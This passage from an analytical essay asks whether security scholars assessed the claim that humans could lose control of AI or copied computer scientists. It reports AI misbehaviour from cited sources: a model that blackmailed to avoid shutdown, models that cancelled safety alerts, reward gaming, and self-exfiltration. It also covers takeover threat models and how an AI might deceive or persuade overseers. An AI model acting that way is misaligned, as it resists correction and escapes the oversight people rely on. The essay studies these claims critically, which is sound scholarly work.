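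The main comparison had 94 participants, and Enke and Zimmermann ran it again with 94 others for three times the money. With the two runs combined, the groups' answers differed in the predicted direction in nine rounds out of ten. According to Enke and Zimmermann's appendix, the median participant with overlapping messages gave answers about two thirds of the way from the correct one to the one that ignores the overlap completely. But most people either dealt with the overlap correctly or ignored it almost entirely. People with better school grades and reasoning test scores did better. Tripling the rewards made people take longer, but they neglected the overlap just as much.

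The error essentially disappeared when there were only two computers and one averaged message. It came back when the experimenters added more messages, even though these required no extra calculation. It shrank by about half when participants faced both set-ups in turn and were told to watch which one applied. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can do the sums but often fail to notice that they need to. Someone who reads a dozen articles on loss of control has many messages and no diagram of who spoke to whom, so there is little reason to expect her to do better than the students.

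The other main study used texts instead of numbers. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) ran five online experiments, each with 240 people living in the United States. Participants read short invented articles or essays about a disputed claim and then rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A third of them, the baseline group, read one text in favour and one against. The other two groups, also a third each, read four in favour and one against. The four texts in favour cited different sources in one group and the same source in the other. The table shows how many points higher agreement was in each of these two groups than in the baseline group.

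| What the texts were about | Four sources | One source, cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| A tax policy in Sweden (student essays) | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, with a question about the sources first | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, among readers who had called separate sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
| A bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

In the first four rows, the gap between the columns was not statistically significant. But with about 80 people in each group, and fewer in the fourth row, the samples were too small to show that readers gave the repeated source and the separate ones equal weight. Agreement was slightly higher with four sources every time, and the gap in the third experiment became significant when Yousif and colleagues dropped the most extreme fifth of answers at each end. Readers probably did discount the repeated source, but much less than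 they should have.

Perhaps participants were right not to discount the repeated source heavily. Yousif and colleagues point out that readers might expect journalists to check a source before citing it, in which case four journalists who pick the same expert give some reason to trust him, as in Coady's argument about followers. To rule this out, the second experiment presented the texts as the work of students, who could not have checked anything, and the result hardly changed. Even then, readers might have supposed that the students had all chosen the most convincing source. The fourth experiment is harder to explain this way, because half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable than articles with one, yet they made much the same error as everyone else.

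The bear was an exception, because readers saw that four reports from one witness amount to one sighting and mostly discounted the repetition. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the error of counting one source more than once is strongest for claims that nobody can check by looking. Loss of control is much closer to a forecast about Japan's economy than to a bear on a school campus, since no one has yet seen it happen and the laboratory evidence needs much interpretation.

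### Reputation as another reason to agree

People also agree in public for reasons other than evidence. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the "availability cascade", in which the more people talk about a risk, the more easily it comes to mind and the more probable it seems, which leads still more people to talk about it. Some join in because they take other people's concern as information. Others join in, or keep quiet about their doubts, because they fear looking ignorant or callous. Kuran and Sunstein were writing about public alarms such as the one over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, and they argued that activists and others with something to gain can set off these cascades deliberately.

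When people conform only because they treat others' choices as information, a little new evidence can change their behavior, as the 5:2 calculation showed. When they conform because dissenters are penalized, Bikhchandani and colleagues expect the conformity to be rigid, and to become more rigid the longer it lasts. So if a community keeps repeating a claim after strong public evidence against it, an information cascade is an unlikely explanation. Its members have either good evidence of their own or something to lose by publicly changing their minds.

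Concern for reputation can also keep people from stating a belief. An IR scholar who warned in 2015 that humans might lose control of machines may have risked sounding as if they had read too much science fiction, and Hinton's resignation from Google could have made the same warning respectable. Some scholars who spoke up after 2023 might therefore have held the view for years, and so spoken after the scientists without copying them. Alternatively, the subject may have become fashionable, and people with no firm view may have found it useful to have one. The published record alone would look very similar in either case.

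### How far the results carry over to scholars

None of these experiments tested scholars at their own work, which differs from the games in several ways. Most importantly, scholars publish reasons. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people can see earlier signals as well as earlier choices. In that version, even a person who follows the crowd reveals her signal to those who come after her, and a long enough run of contrary signals will reverse the crowd's choice. An article that states its reasons adds evidence in the same way if the reasons are the scholar's own.

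In the urn game everyone has to announce a guess, so rejections are as visible as adoptions. Scholars can stay silent, and an IR scholar who finds loss of control far-fetched will usually write about something else. Later writers then see the endorsements but few of the rejections, and could easily think the field more united than it is. A careful reader would allow for the missing doubters, but that correction is harder than the one many of the Bonn students failed to make, even though they had been told the whole procedure.

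Another difference is that the players act in a fixed order, while a scholar can wait for better experiments on AI models. This should reduce copying, at least among scholars who care more about being right than about publishing early. It also means that the first to publish are the most eager, not necessarily the best informed.

The urn game pays players only for being right, but an academic can also build a reputation by attacking a view that everyone else holds. This reward for disagreeing makes a cascade less likely, but it also makes dissent less informative, because a scholar who would attack any popular claim would attack true ones too.

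The model also gives every player a private signal, and a cascade does harm because those signals go unused. Most IR scholars have no private signal about the technical premise, so they hide nothing by following the computer scientists, but they have many about the political premise. A specialist who has spent thirty years on arms control might have good grounds to think that governments would contain a dangerous system, and might keep them to herself because all her colleagues sound alarmed. Observers would then lose the evidence they had consulted IR scholars to get.

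Nobody who wrote after 2023 was in the position of the first player, who has only her own draw to go on. Suppose the scholars were at even odds on the technical premise, the scientists' warning had a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the earlier example, and each scholar had a private signal that is right two times in three. If the first scholar's signal points against the premise, her odds are still 3 to 2 in its favour, so she endorses it. The second scholar does the same, because the warning alone is enough to start a cascade. Since the scholars endorse the premise whatever their signals, an observer who has already heard the warning learns nothing from them. A scholar would reject the premise only if her own evidence pointed against it and was of a kind that is right more than three times in four.

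## What security scholars' writings give as their reasons

Unlike the players in the urn game, scholars publish their reasons, which may show whether they examined the technical premise themselves or took it from computer scientists.

The table below sorts nine writers or teams of writers by how they treat that premise. The sample is not random. It comes from searches for security scholars and analysts who had written about AGI or about losing control of AI, and everything in it is in English and free to read online. Six of the nine wrote for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania: Weisiger, and the contributors to the five papers in Perry World House and RAND's September 2025 volume. Another entry is the international-law paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Goldstein wrote *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* for the Council on Foreign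 Relations, an American think tank. The last entry is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whose views come from two recordings: Walker's 2025 interview with him, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, and a later episode of Fukuyama's own podcast about AI as a threat to humanity, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*.

Searches like these find people who think the subject is worth writing about, so the table can show what sorts of reasons such people give but not how common each sort is among IR scholars. Several entries fit the four treatments only roughly because the writer never mentions the premise.

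| Writer | Field | Date | Treatment of the technical premise | Whom the writer cites for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon | International relations | September 2025 | Abstains on AI with its own agency, but assesses what any AI could do | Nobody on agency; RAND researchers on the limits of AI |
| Kreps | International relations | September 2025 | Leaves it out by defining AGI as a tool | Nobody |
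| Mueller | Security analysis | September 2025 | Sets it aside in a footnote as unlikely soon | Nobody |
| Vaynman and Volpe | International relations | September 2025 | Leave it out; reason about what follows if AGI arrives | Nobody |
| Brundage | AI policy, formerly at OpenAI | September 2025 | Assesses and accepts it | Nobody on loss of control |
| Weisiger | International relations | November 2025 | Abstains on whether AGI is near, then reasons conditionally | Nobody |
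| Fukuyama | Political science | 2025 and later | Declines to forecast, then accepts an existential threat | Nobody by name |
| Goldstein | Security analysis | 2026 | Defers | Hinton, Bengio, AI executives, company reports |
| *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* | International law | March 2025 | Mostly defers | Bostrom, Russell, Hinton, Bengio and many others |

Most entries in the last column are "Nobody" because most of these writers do not assert the premise, not because they reached it independently.

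### The RAND and Perry World House papers

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five "hard national security problems" that AGI could pose:

1. A sudden "wonder weapon" could give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first.
2. The balance of power between states could shift.
3. People without expertise could learn to make weapons of mass destruction.
4. "Artificial entities with their own agency" could threaten global security.
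5. Relations between rival states could become less stable.

Only the fourth problem is close to loss of control. Mitre and Predd also helped to edit the September volume. RAND funded its side of that work partly with philanthropic gifts. The editors asked contributors how the race to AGI would affect international security, and they mostly use "instability" to mean conflict between states. So a contributor who doesn't mention machines escaping control may just have been answering the question.

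James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who studies why states go to war, starts from Mitre and Predd's list. He thinks that wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a preventive attack. He wants governments to pay more attention to non-experts with dangerous weapons and, to some extent, to instability. His only comment on machines with their own agency, the fourth item on the list, is "I do not have considered views on (4)."

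Fearon's case against wonder weapons comes from the theory of nuclear deterrence. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a weak state can make invasion too dangerous. His example is North Korea, which has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy. AGI would change this only if it let its owner destroy all of an enemy's weapons in one strike, or stop nearly all of them in flight. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. As an illustration, a strike that took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of working, would succeed 37 per cent of the time, and Fearon thinks a real one would involve many thousands of uncertain steps. He points out that an enemy could get around a perfect missile shield by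 smuggling in small warheads, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon also objects to a style of argument he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, he argues, then racing to build it makes no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. The only rational policy would be to destroy all such work at once, by force if necessary. He imagines an exchange in which someone who argues this way suggests that AGI could break into a country's nuclear command system. Fearon replies that the country should cut the system off from outside networks. The other person then suggests that AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system. Fearon has no answer to that, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five worst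 problems.

He then proposes limits that should hold for any machine, however intelligent. It could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It could not predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because too many small interactions affect the outcome. It could not find a way of combining people's preferences that meets the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions, because Arrow proved that none exists. A brilliant weapon design would still need factories, trained units and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another. Fearon relies on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, for the strongest of these claims. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no computer could combine sensor data well enough to make a disarming strike reliable.

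These limits are relevant to the technical premise, although Fearon takes no position on the problem it describes. A system that turned against its makers would also be unable to predict a private coin toss, and it would need people or robots to build whatever it designed. His paper therefore gives some reason to think the premise is less likely, and he did not get that reason from the computer scientists who issued the warnings of 2023.

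This is a weak reason, though, because Fearon had a different danger in mind. He asks what AGI would let "its master" do, which assumes that it has one. Governments can be deterred because they have cities to lose, and a machine may have nothing comparable. An AI system could also escape control without disarming a nuclear power, as long as it kept running where nobody could stop it. The threat Fearon has no answer for, that a machine might manipulate the people in charge, is one Hinton also stresses. Fearon calls it "fanciful" that AGI could quickly bring huge majorities to believe whatever it wanted, but a machine might need to persuade only a few people.

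Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, rules out loss of control by definition, describing AGI as "not an artificial person but a general-purpose engine of prediction and planning". She thinks the dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when rival states cannot judge one another's progress and may assume the worst. She would therefore prefer a fast race, provided governments can see enough of each other's test results and computing power to follow it. AGI might then help both sides foresee how a crisis would unfold.

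Kreps objects to "doom-laden rhetoric", which could make her seem sceptical about loss of control. The only fault in AI that she discusses at any length is hallucination, in which a model produces false statements. She says that hallucinations are rare and becoming less frequent, but cites no evidence. Producing false statements is a different fault from pursuing a wrong goal. Her definition of AI as an engine of prediction and planning does not make the technical premise any less likely, because such an engine could also have a wrong goal.

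Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, does judge a related danger in a footnote. He sets aside the possibility that AI will take control of military forces on a large scale and start wars by itself, which "at least in the near term seems unlikely and avoidable", but he gives no reason or source. Mueller knows a great deal about how wars start, but whether software could seize weapons in the next few years is mainly a question about software and how armed forces connect it to weapons.

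Mueller is more useful on who is making claims about AGI. He writes that companies and individuals in the industry have strong incentives to exaggerate its military potential, because that encourages investment. Here he is judging how far to trust a source, as the good judge of forecasters does in Coady's reply to Goldman. His point could matter a lot to someone who had taken the industry's forecasts at face value. But most readers already know that companies talk up their products, and Mueller is discussing claims that AGI will be powerful, not claims that it will be hard to control.

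Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, provide the volume's best evidence for the political premise, although they never mention loss of control. In earlier research they compared the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years by how easily an outsider could tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely each technology had spread through a country's economy and armed forces. Nuclear technology is fairly easy to inspect because it occupies a few special facilities, and a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and are everywhere, so inspectors with enough access to check a treaty would also see secrets that no state wants to reveal.

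They conclude that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for general AI models. If they are right, governments would also find it hard to check a ban on training dangerous systems, which makes the political premise more likely to be true. Vaynman and Volpe had published the theory in 2023, in an article about technologies with both civilian and military uses, so they did not devise it to support a warning about AI.

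Their proposed remedy is a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks or special hardware. This would do little about loss of control, because a misaligned system might well be a commercial product that its maker had correctly labelled as civilian.

### Brundage's warning

The one contributor who argues for the technical premise is not an IR scholar. Miles Brundage worked on policy research at OpenAI before he wrote his paper, and his reasons are about how developers build AI systems:

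- The training data are too vast for people to review, and researchers struggle to make sense of what happens inside the models.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards, can give it incentives that differ from human interests. Coding systems sometimes produce what they expect people to accept as a solution instead of solving the problem.
- As systems improve, they more often know what people want, but it is harder to make them care about it.
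- A system with almost any goal may find it useful to copy itself out of the network where its developers keep it, so that they cannot interfere.

The last reason is a version of instrumental convergence. Brundage also predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He sees reason to hope that solutions exist, although nobody yet has a comprehensive one.

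So Brundage has assessed the premise, and an observer could check several of his claims. But he belongs to the community that issued the warnings of 2023, so anyone who has already considered AI specialists' opinions should treat his as one more of them.

Brundage and the arms control specialists have read each other's work but disagree about inspection. He cites an article by Vaynman and Andrew Coe on why arms control is rare, and Vaynman and Volpe cite a paper he led on how to verify claims about AI. Brundage thinks that governments could monitor the most advanced AI because it needs huge clusters of chips that only a few companies can make, and he wants a system partly modelled on the nuclear agency. Since scholars who read each other can still reach different conclusions, agreement between them that inspection was possible would have been stronger evidence than if one side had simply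 copied the other.

### Weisiger's reasons and Fearon's

Two months later, Weisiger reached much the same conclusion as Fearon about military advantage. Opponents in war avoid being predictable, he argues, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany defeated France in 1940 with a very risky plan, and French and British commanders could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood it sooner. An AGI might have chosen the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led to new defences, from jamming equipment to simple nets. American military power did not give the United States the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq.

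Weisiger infers that being first to AGI would bring smaller advantages than many people expect. Leaders who agreed would have less reason for secrecy and haste, which might give developers more time to make their systems safe. His conclusion makes the political premise less likely, but only if leaders believe it. He says that military AI will be destabilising if they accept exaggerated claims.

His one observation about the machines themselves is that current AI solves hard problems but fails at basic reasoning, so a military AGI would probably have blind spots that an enemy could exploit. People trying to regain control of a system could exploit them too. But a system that fails in unexpected ways is also harder to make safe, so it is not obvious whether his observation should make anyone more or less worried.

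Fearon and Weisiger agree that AGI would not transform war, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be, because both learned the same theory of nuclear deterrence and wrote for the same research centre in the same autumn. They resemble the people in Barnett's example who all judge the sex of chickens by the same rule. If the lessons of nuclear history do not apply to AGI, both are wrong, and neither can correct the other. An observer who discounts worried scholars for relying on the same few computer scientists should also discount reassuring ones for relying on the same body of theory.

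### Fukuyama and delegation

Fukuyama, best known for *The End of History and the Last Man*, told Walker that he didn't like to speculate about AI. He said Thomas Edison could have foreseen almost none of the uses of electricity. He did expect rapid change, because "that's what everybody around here seems to think". He teaches at Stanford, in Silicon Valley, so he was deferring to the people around him. He also expected people to eventually give machines power over life and death, which would be a much sharper problem for society than the kinds of delegation we have now. He did not call it a threat to human survival.

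The later podcast episode is about AI's "existential threat to humanity", and its subtitle begins, "We are going to delegate too much authority to machines". So Fukuyama's concern seems to have grown, although he had already described this mechanism to Walker. Neither the interview nor the episode's published description shows what persuaded him that the problem threatened humanity as a whole.

The argument about delegation does appear to be his own. He told Walker that it began with a study of army organisation that he and Abram Shulsky wrote at RAND in the late 1990s. They found that the US army had learned from German military doctrine to leave as many decisions as possible to junior officers, who know what is happening on the ground. Fukuyama saw the same principle at Toyota, where any worker on the assembly line could stop production by pulling a cord. In a 2013 article he argued that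 the right amount of authority to delegate depends on the ability of the people who receive it. Economists at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, can use their own judgment, while airport security staff need simple rules.

Applied to machines, this principle implies that more capable AI systems should have more authority. It could explain why armies and companies will hand over decisions even if they are nervous about it, since those that refuse may perform worse. This independently supports the political premise, particularly the claim that people will give AI systems the opportunity to do harm. But delegation to junior officers works because they mostly want what their generals want. Delegation to machines becomes a catastrophe if the machines have different goals. That they will is the technical premise, and a theory of bureaucracy doesn't help in judging it.

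Fukuyama's argument bears more directly on passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance and can happen even if no AI has a wrong goal. An expert on institutions is well placed to judge whether officials can ever take back a power they have delegated.

Some of what he told Walker is a reason to worry less about machines that scheme. He thinks that mathematically minded people misunderstand intelligence. In his view, political judgment depends on experience and on knowledge of a particular place, and he doubts that a computer could easily acquire either. If he is right, it would be harder for an AI system to outmanoeuvre people in politics than its designers suppose. This view is as much his own as the argument about delegation.

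### Writers who rely on the industry

Goldstein is an adjunct senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former managing director of a technology investment firm. The full title of his piece ends with "and the Industry Knows It", which fairly summarizes his evidence. He relies on an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on a book by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, and on a report by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He also quotes the pause letter, Bengio, Hinton and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

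These sources overlap more than they appear to. Goldstein describes a test in which an Anthropic model used blackmail to try to avoid being shut down. He then describes "another test" by "a safety lab", in which many of sixteen models cancelled safety alerts and left a hypothetical executive to die. Anthropic's researchers published that test too. Goldstein also cites Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, as a veteran of the nuclear age who had "also" raised the alarm. But he quotes Kissinger's last book, which Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, so Kissinger's and Schmidt's warnings are not fully independent.

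Some of Goldstein's evidence concerns a different danger, because he uses "crisis of control" to cover malicious people who obtain dangerous tools as well as AI systems that evade their makers. In one of his most alarming examples, researchers rewarded a drug-discovery model for toxicity, and it proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. The model did what the researchers asked, so this would not count as a loss of control under the definition that Bengio and colleagues use.

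Goldstein's own judgments are about politics. He expects no effective regulation from Washington for years and thinks only the companies can contain the risk, by agreeing on common tests and jointly paying for an independent research institute. He calls this "a long shot". Someone who trusts his knowledge of Washington has some reason to think the political premise more likely. On the technical premise, he only passes on what AI companies and scientists told him.

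Political scientists and technologists were already writing together in 2023. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, published an essay on governing AI with Suleyman that year. Their essay is one opinion, and Suleyman ran an AI company. Kissinger published an essay on AI arms control the same year with Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. Neither was a technologist, but Kissinger had already written *The Age of AI* with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Kreps, who quotes the book as an example of the alarm she rejects, cites an edition from 2022, so Hinton's resignation in 2023 cannot have been what first worried Kissinger. Co-authorship shows that ideas could pass between a strategist and a technology executive, but not in which direction, and Schmidt may have learned to worry about arms races from Kissinger.

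*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by three law professors, starts from the claim that "many experts in the field are warning" of an existential threat. Its footnote cites Bostrom, a textbook that Russell co-wrote, the physicist Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. The footnote also lists Hinton, Bengio and several heads of AI companies, along with the podcaster Lex Fridman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who have little expertise on whether engineers can control AI. It adds that "the list is long and it is growing," but a longer list adds little independent evidence if the people on it read one another's work.

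The professors and Goldstein quote the same sentence from the pause letter. The lead author, Bryan Druzin, also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so his article does not add a new person to those already warning about AI.

The legal argument requires only that the risk is not zero. It relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not put off preventing a possible irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. The professors acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI poses an existential threat, and say that most experts who warn of one do not claim it is probable. If the argument is sound, it is about as sound when the risk is 1 per cent as when it is 50, so accepting it gives no reason to think the risk is closer to one figure than the other.

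### What a citation shows

A citation points readers to a source, which may not be where the author got the idea. A professor who became worried after talking with a former student at an AI company would probably not cite the conversation. She might cite Hinton, because her readers have heard of him. A scholar who had spent months on the experiments might cite him for the same reason. Authors also add references after they have made up their minds, sometimes because a reviewer asked for them.

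A citation reveals little about whether a scholar is an assessor or a copier. In the earlier example, an endorsement by a scholar who might be either moved the observer from 25 per cent to about 30. Suppose that, among scholars who endorse the premise, copiers cite famous computer scientists with probability 0.9 and assessors with probability 0.7. If the scholar cites them, the observer should move to 29 per cent instead of 30.

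A missing citation doesn't show independence either. Brundage cites nobody for his account of loss of control, presumably because he had worked among people who discuss it every day. When Fukuyama told Walker he expected rapid change, the only source he gave was the people around him, and he might not have mentioned them in a written article.

A scholar's reasons are more informative than the references if a copier would be unlikely to give them. Suppose that half of the assessors who endorse the premise make a point that requires close knowledge of the experiments, and that only one copier in twenty does. Such a point would raise the observer's probability from 25 per cent to about 37 per cent, close to the 40 per cent she would reach if she knew that the scholar was an assessor. None of the six Perry World House texts discusses a particular experiment on misaligned behaviour. Goldstein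 describes several, but he does not ask whether the artificial set-ups explain the results.

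## Where security researchers tested the claim themselves

Some security researchers have themselves analysed what an AI could do with the world's nuclear weapons, modelled races between states, and had players respond to a fictional attack by rogue machines. Most of this work assumes that humans could lose control of AI in order to study the consequences. The part that examines that assumption relies mainly on experiments by AI companies.

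### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND, an American research institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the three began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too numerous, adaptable and dispersed.

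One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failed scenarios could not prove it. The team analysed three: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. They asked whether an AI could kill every human being in these ways. They did not count the collapse of civilisation or consider whether an AI would ever try.

They ruled out nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The team also considered how an AI might cause a launch. A government could give it a part in the decision, it could deceive the people who decide, or it could break into the systems. According to the Associated Press story *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the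 team thought current safeguards were too strict for any of this to work "at present", but said that could change if governments bring AI models into the decision chain.

They could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, a disease would have to spare no more than about one person in 1.6 million. He thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come close to that, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off, while the power stations and data centres it ran on were losing their staff.

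The planet-heating scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the Earth uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, and industry could make that much. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling the scenario "a true extinction threat" and a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis. But the team added that it was unclear how AI would contribute. People could make the gases without AI, so the finding is stronger evidence that the gases are dangerous than that AI is.

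From the three scenarios the team drew four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to keep running without human maintainers;
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection.

The first item depends on the technical premise, since an AI might acquire such an objective through misalignment, and RAND simply assumed it. Vermeer writes that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He also mentions that developers have seen models capable of scheming, but this is the developers' finding.

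The rest of the study provides almost no evidence for or against the technical premise. The world has too few warheads to kill everyone whether or not engineers learn to align AI, so a competent team would have reached that result in either case, and the result has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The study matters more to someone who wants to know how bad a loss of control would be. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and a 30 per cent chance that everyone would then die, so her probability of extinction is 3 per cent. If RAND persuades her to lower the 30 to 10, her probability of extinction falls to 1 per cent, but her probability of losing control is still 10 per cent.

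It is disputed whether she should lower the 30. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that an AI could take control without killing everyone, as conquerors usually do. German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that took control this way could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. This answers the third item on RAND's list well, because an AI that still needed human maintainers could keep them alive until it had robots to replace them.

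The comparison with Rotterdam is weaker. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb another city, so an AI would first need comparable force, which is RAND's second requirement. The Dutch also got their government back five years later with the help of foreign armies, whereas humans who lost control to an AI would have no clear way to regain it. But the Observatory is right that an AI could take control without being able to kill everybody, so RAND's doubts about extinction are not doubts about loss of control. The Observatory also praises RAND for studying what AI could do and setting alignment aside, so both agree that the study did not cover alignment.

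The study does offer independence, because the team reasoned from figures on ash, farmland and population that didn't come from Hinton or Bengio. The team also expected to find no threat, so its failure to rule out disease is more informative than the same result would be from people who already feared AI.

### Limits that bind any machine

In 2025 Moon also published a paper with Edward Geist, the RAND researcher on whom Fearon relies for his doubts about a disarming strike. The paper is about what even superintelligent computers cannot do. It bears on the technical premise more directly than the extinction study does, because a machine that faces fixed limits should be easier to control. According to Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Vermeer and another RAND researcher, Heitzenrater, built on the paper by proposing security systems based on physical and informational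 limits that no intelligence can get around. A hostile AI would then have to use methods with a good chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people.

The one-time pad, a standard example from cryptography, shows such a limit. Two officers share a secret string of random bits, as long as the message and never reused. To send the message 0110 with the key 1010, the first officer writes 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1100. For an AI that intercepts 1100, all 16 possible keys are equally likely, and each of the 16 possible messages would have produced 1100 under exactly one of them. The likelihood ratio between any two messages is therefore 1, so the AI learns nothing about which one was sent, however intelligent it is.

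The AI could still steal the key or talk one of the officers into revealing it, so Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach leaves persuasion as the main danger, which Fearon also had no answer to. How reassuring this is depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose an AI must persuade five people in turn, with an 80 per cent chance each time. Its chance of persuading all five is 0.8^5, or 33 per cent. If nobody notices its failures and it can try ten separate groups of five, its chance of succeeding at least once is 98 per cent. If the first refusal leads someone to raise the alarm and shut it down, its chance stays at 33 per cent.

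Limits like these make it less likely that a misaligned system would be hard to control, which is half of the technical premise. They do not affect the other half, whether developers will build misaligned systems. They also protect only people who use them, so the argument still depends on the political premise. Gruetzemacher thinks governments would accept such precautions more readily than a pause in AI development. His examples include power plants with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and hardware that will not let autonomous machines act without cryptographic permission.

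He is less optimistic about stopping an AI that has already escaped. Such a system would depend on data centres, networks, power, factories and robots, so governments could contain it by shutting those down. But a long power cut would also stop life-support equipment and disrupt the food supply, so officials might hesitate. He argues that they would be more likely to act if they had prepared for the damage. This is a judgement about how governments behave in emergencies, and security scholars should have their own evidence on that.

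### A race between two states

Students of arms races also use game theory to study how competition affects safety. In the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager used a formal model of a technology race to study how information and uncertainty affect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modeled such races at Oxford in the 2010s, before IR scholars did. A two-state version of the Oxford model is simple enough to solve by hand and shows why information matters.

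Each state has a capability c, which reflects its talent, chips and money, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the state with the higher c − s finishes first. The winner keeps control of its system with probability s. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e is the loser's enmity towards the winner. If the winner loses control, both get 0.

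Suppose first that both states know that one leads by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which would be worth s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays if

s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

So the leader can maintain safety of at most d/e, its lead divided by enmity, unless its lead is large enough to allow perfect safety. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows safety of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2. If the two states are tied, both abandon safety completely.

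Now suppose that neither state knows how far along either of them is, only that each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and m. If both choose the same safety s, each wins half the time. A state that adds a small amount x of safety gains x when it wins, or x/2 on average. But with probability x/m the extra caution costs it the race, and each such defeat costs it s − s(1 − e), or es. The two effects balance when

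x/2 = (x/m) × es, which gives s = m/(2e).

If m and e are both 0.5, each state chooses safety of 0.5 and the winner loses control half the time. If the states could see each other's progress, the lead would average m/3, so safety would average m/(3e), or one third, and the winner would lose control two thirds of the time. In this model, better information makes the race more dangerous because states cut safety drastically when they can see they are nearly level.

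Kreps favours such openness as a way to avoid war. The model leaves out war and she says little about safety, so both could be right about the danger they cover. Someone who cares about both dangers would have to decide which is larger, and the model can't be used to compare them.

The model also shows how little such work can reveal about the technical premise. It assumes that a state that takes enough care will certainly keep control. If alignment were so hard that the winner kept control only with probability a × s, where a is some fraction, every payoff that depends on keeping control would be multiplied by a. That factor cancels from both sides of each calculation, so both states would choose the same safety as before. With a = 0.5, the states that could not see each other's progress would lose control 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. The value of a has to come from computer science,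 because a model of the race cannot supply it.

### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

The other theoretical argument, in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), starts from the proposal that the United States should build superintelligence before China does. They say the proposal rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and mainly want to survive. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should be afraid of the race.

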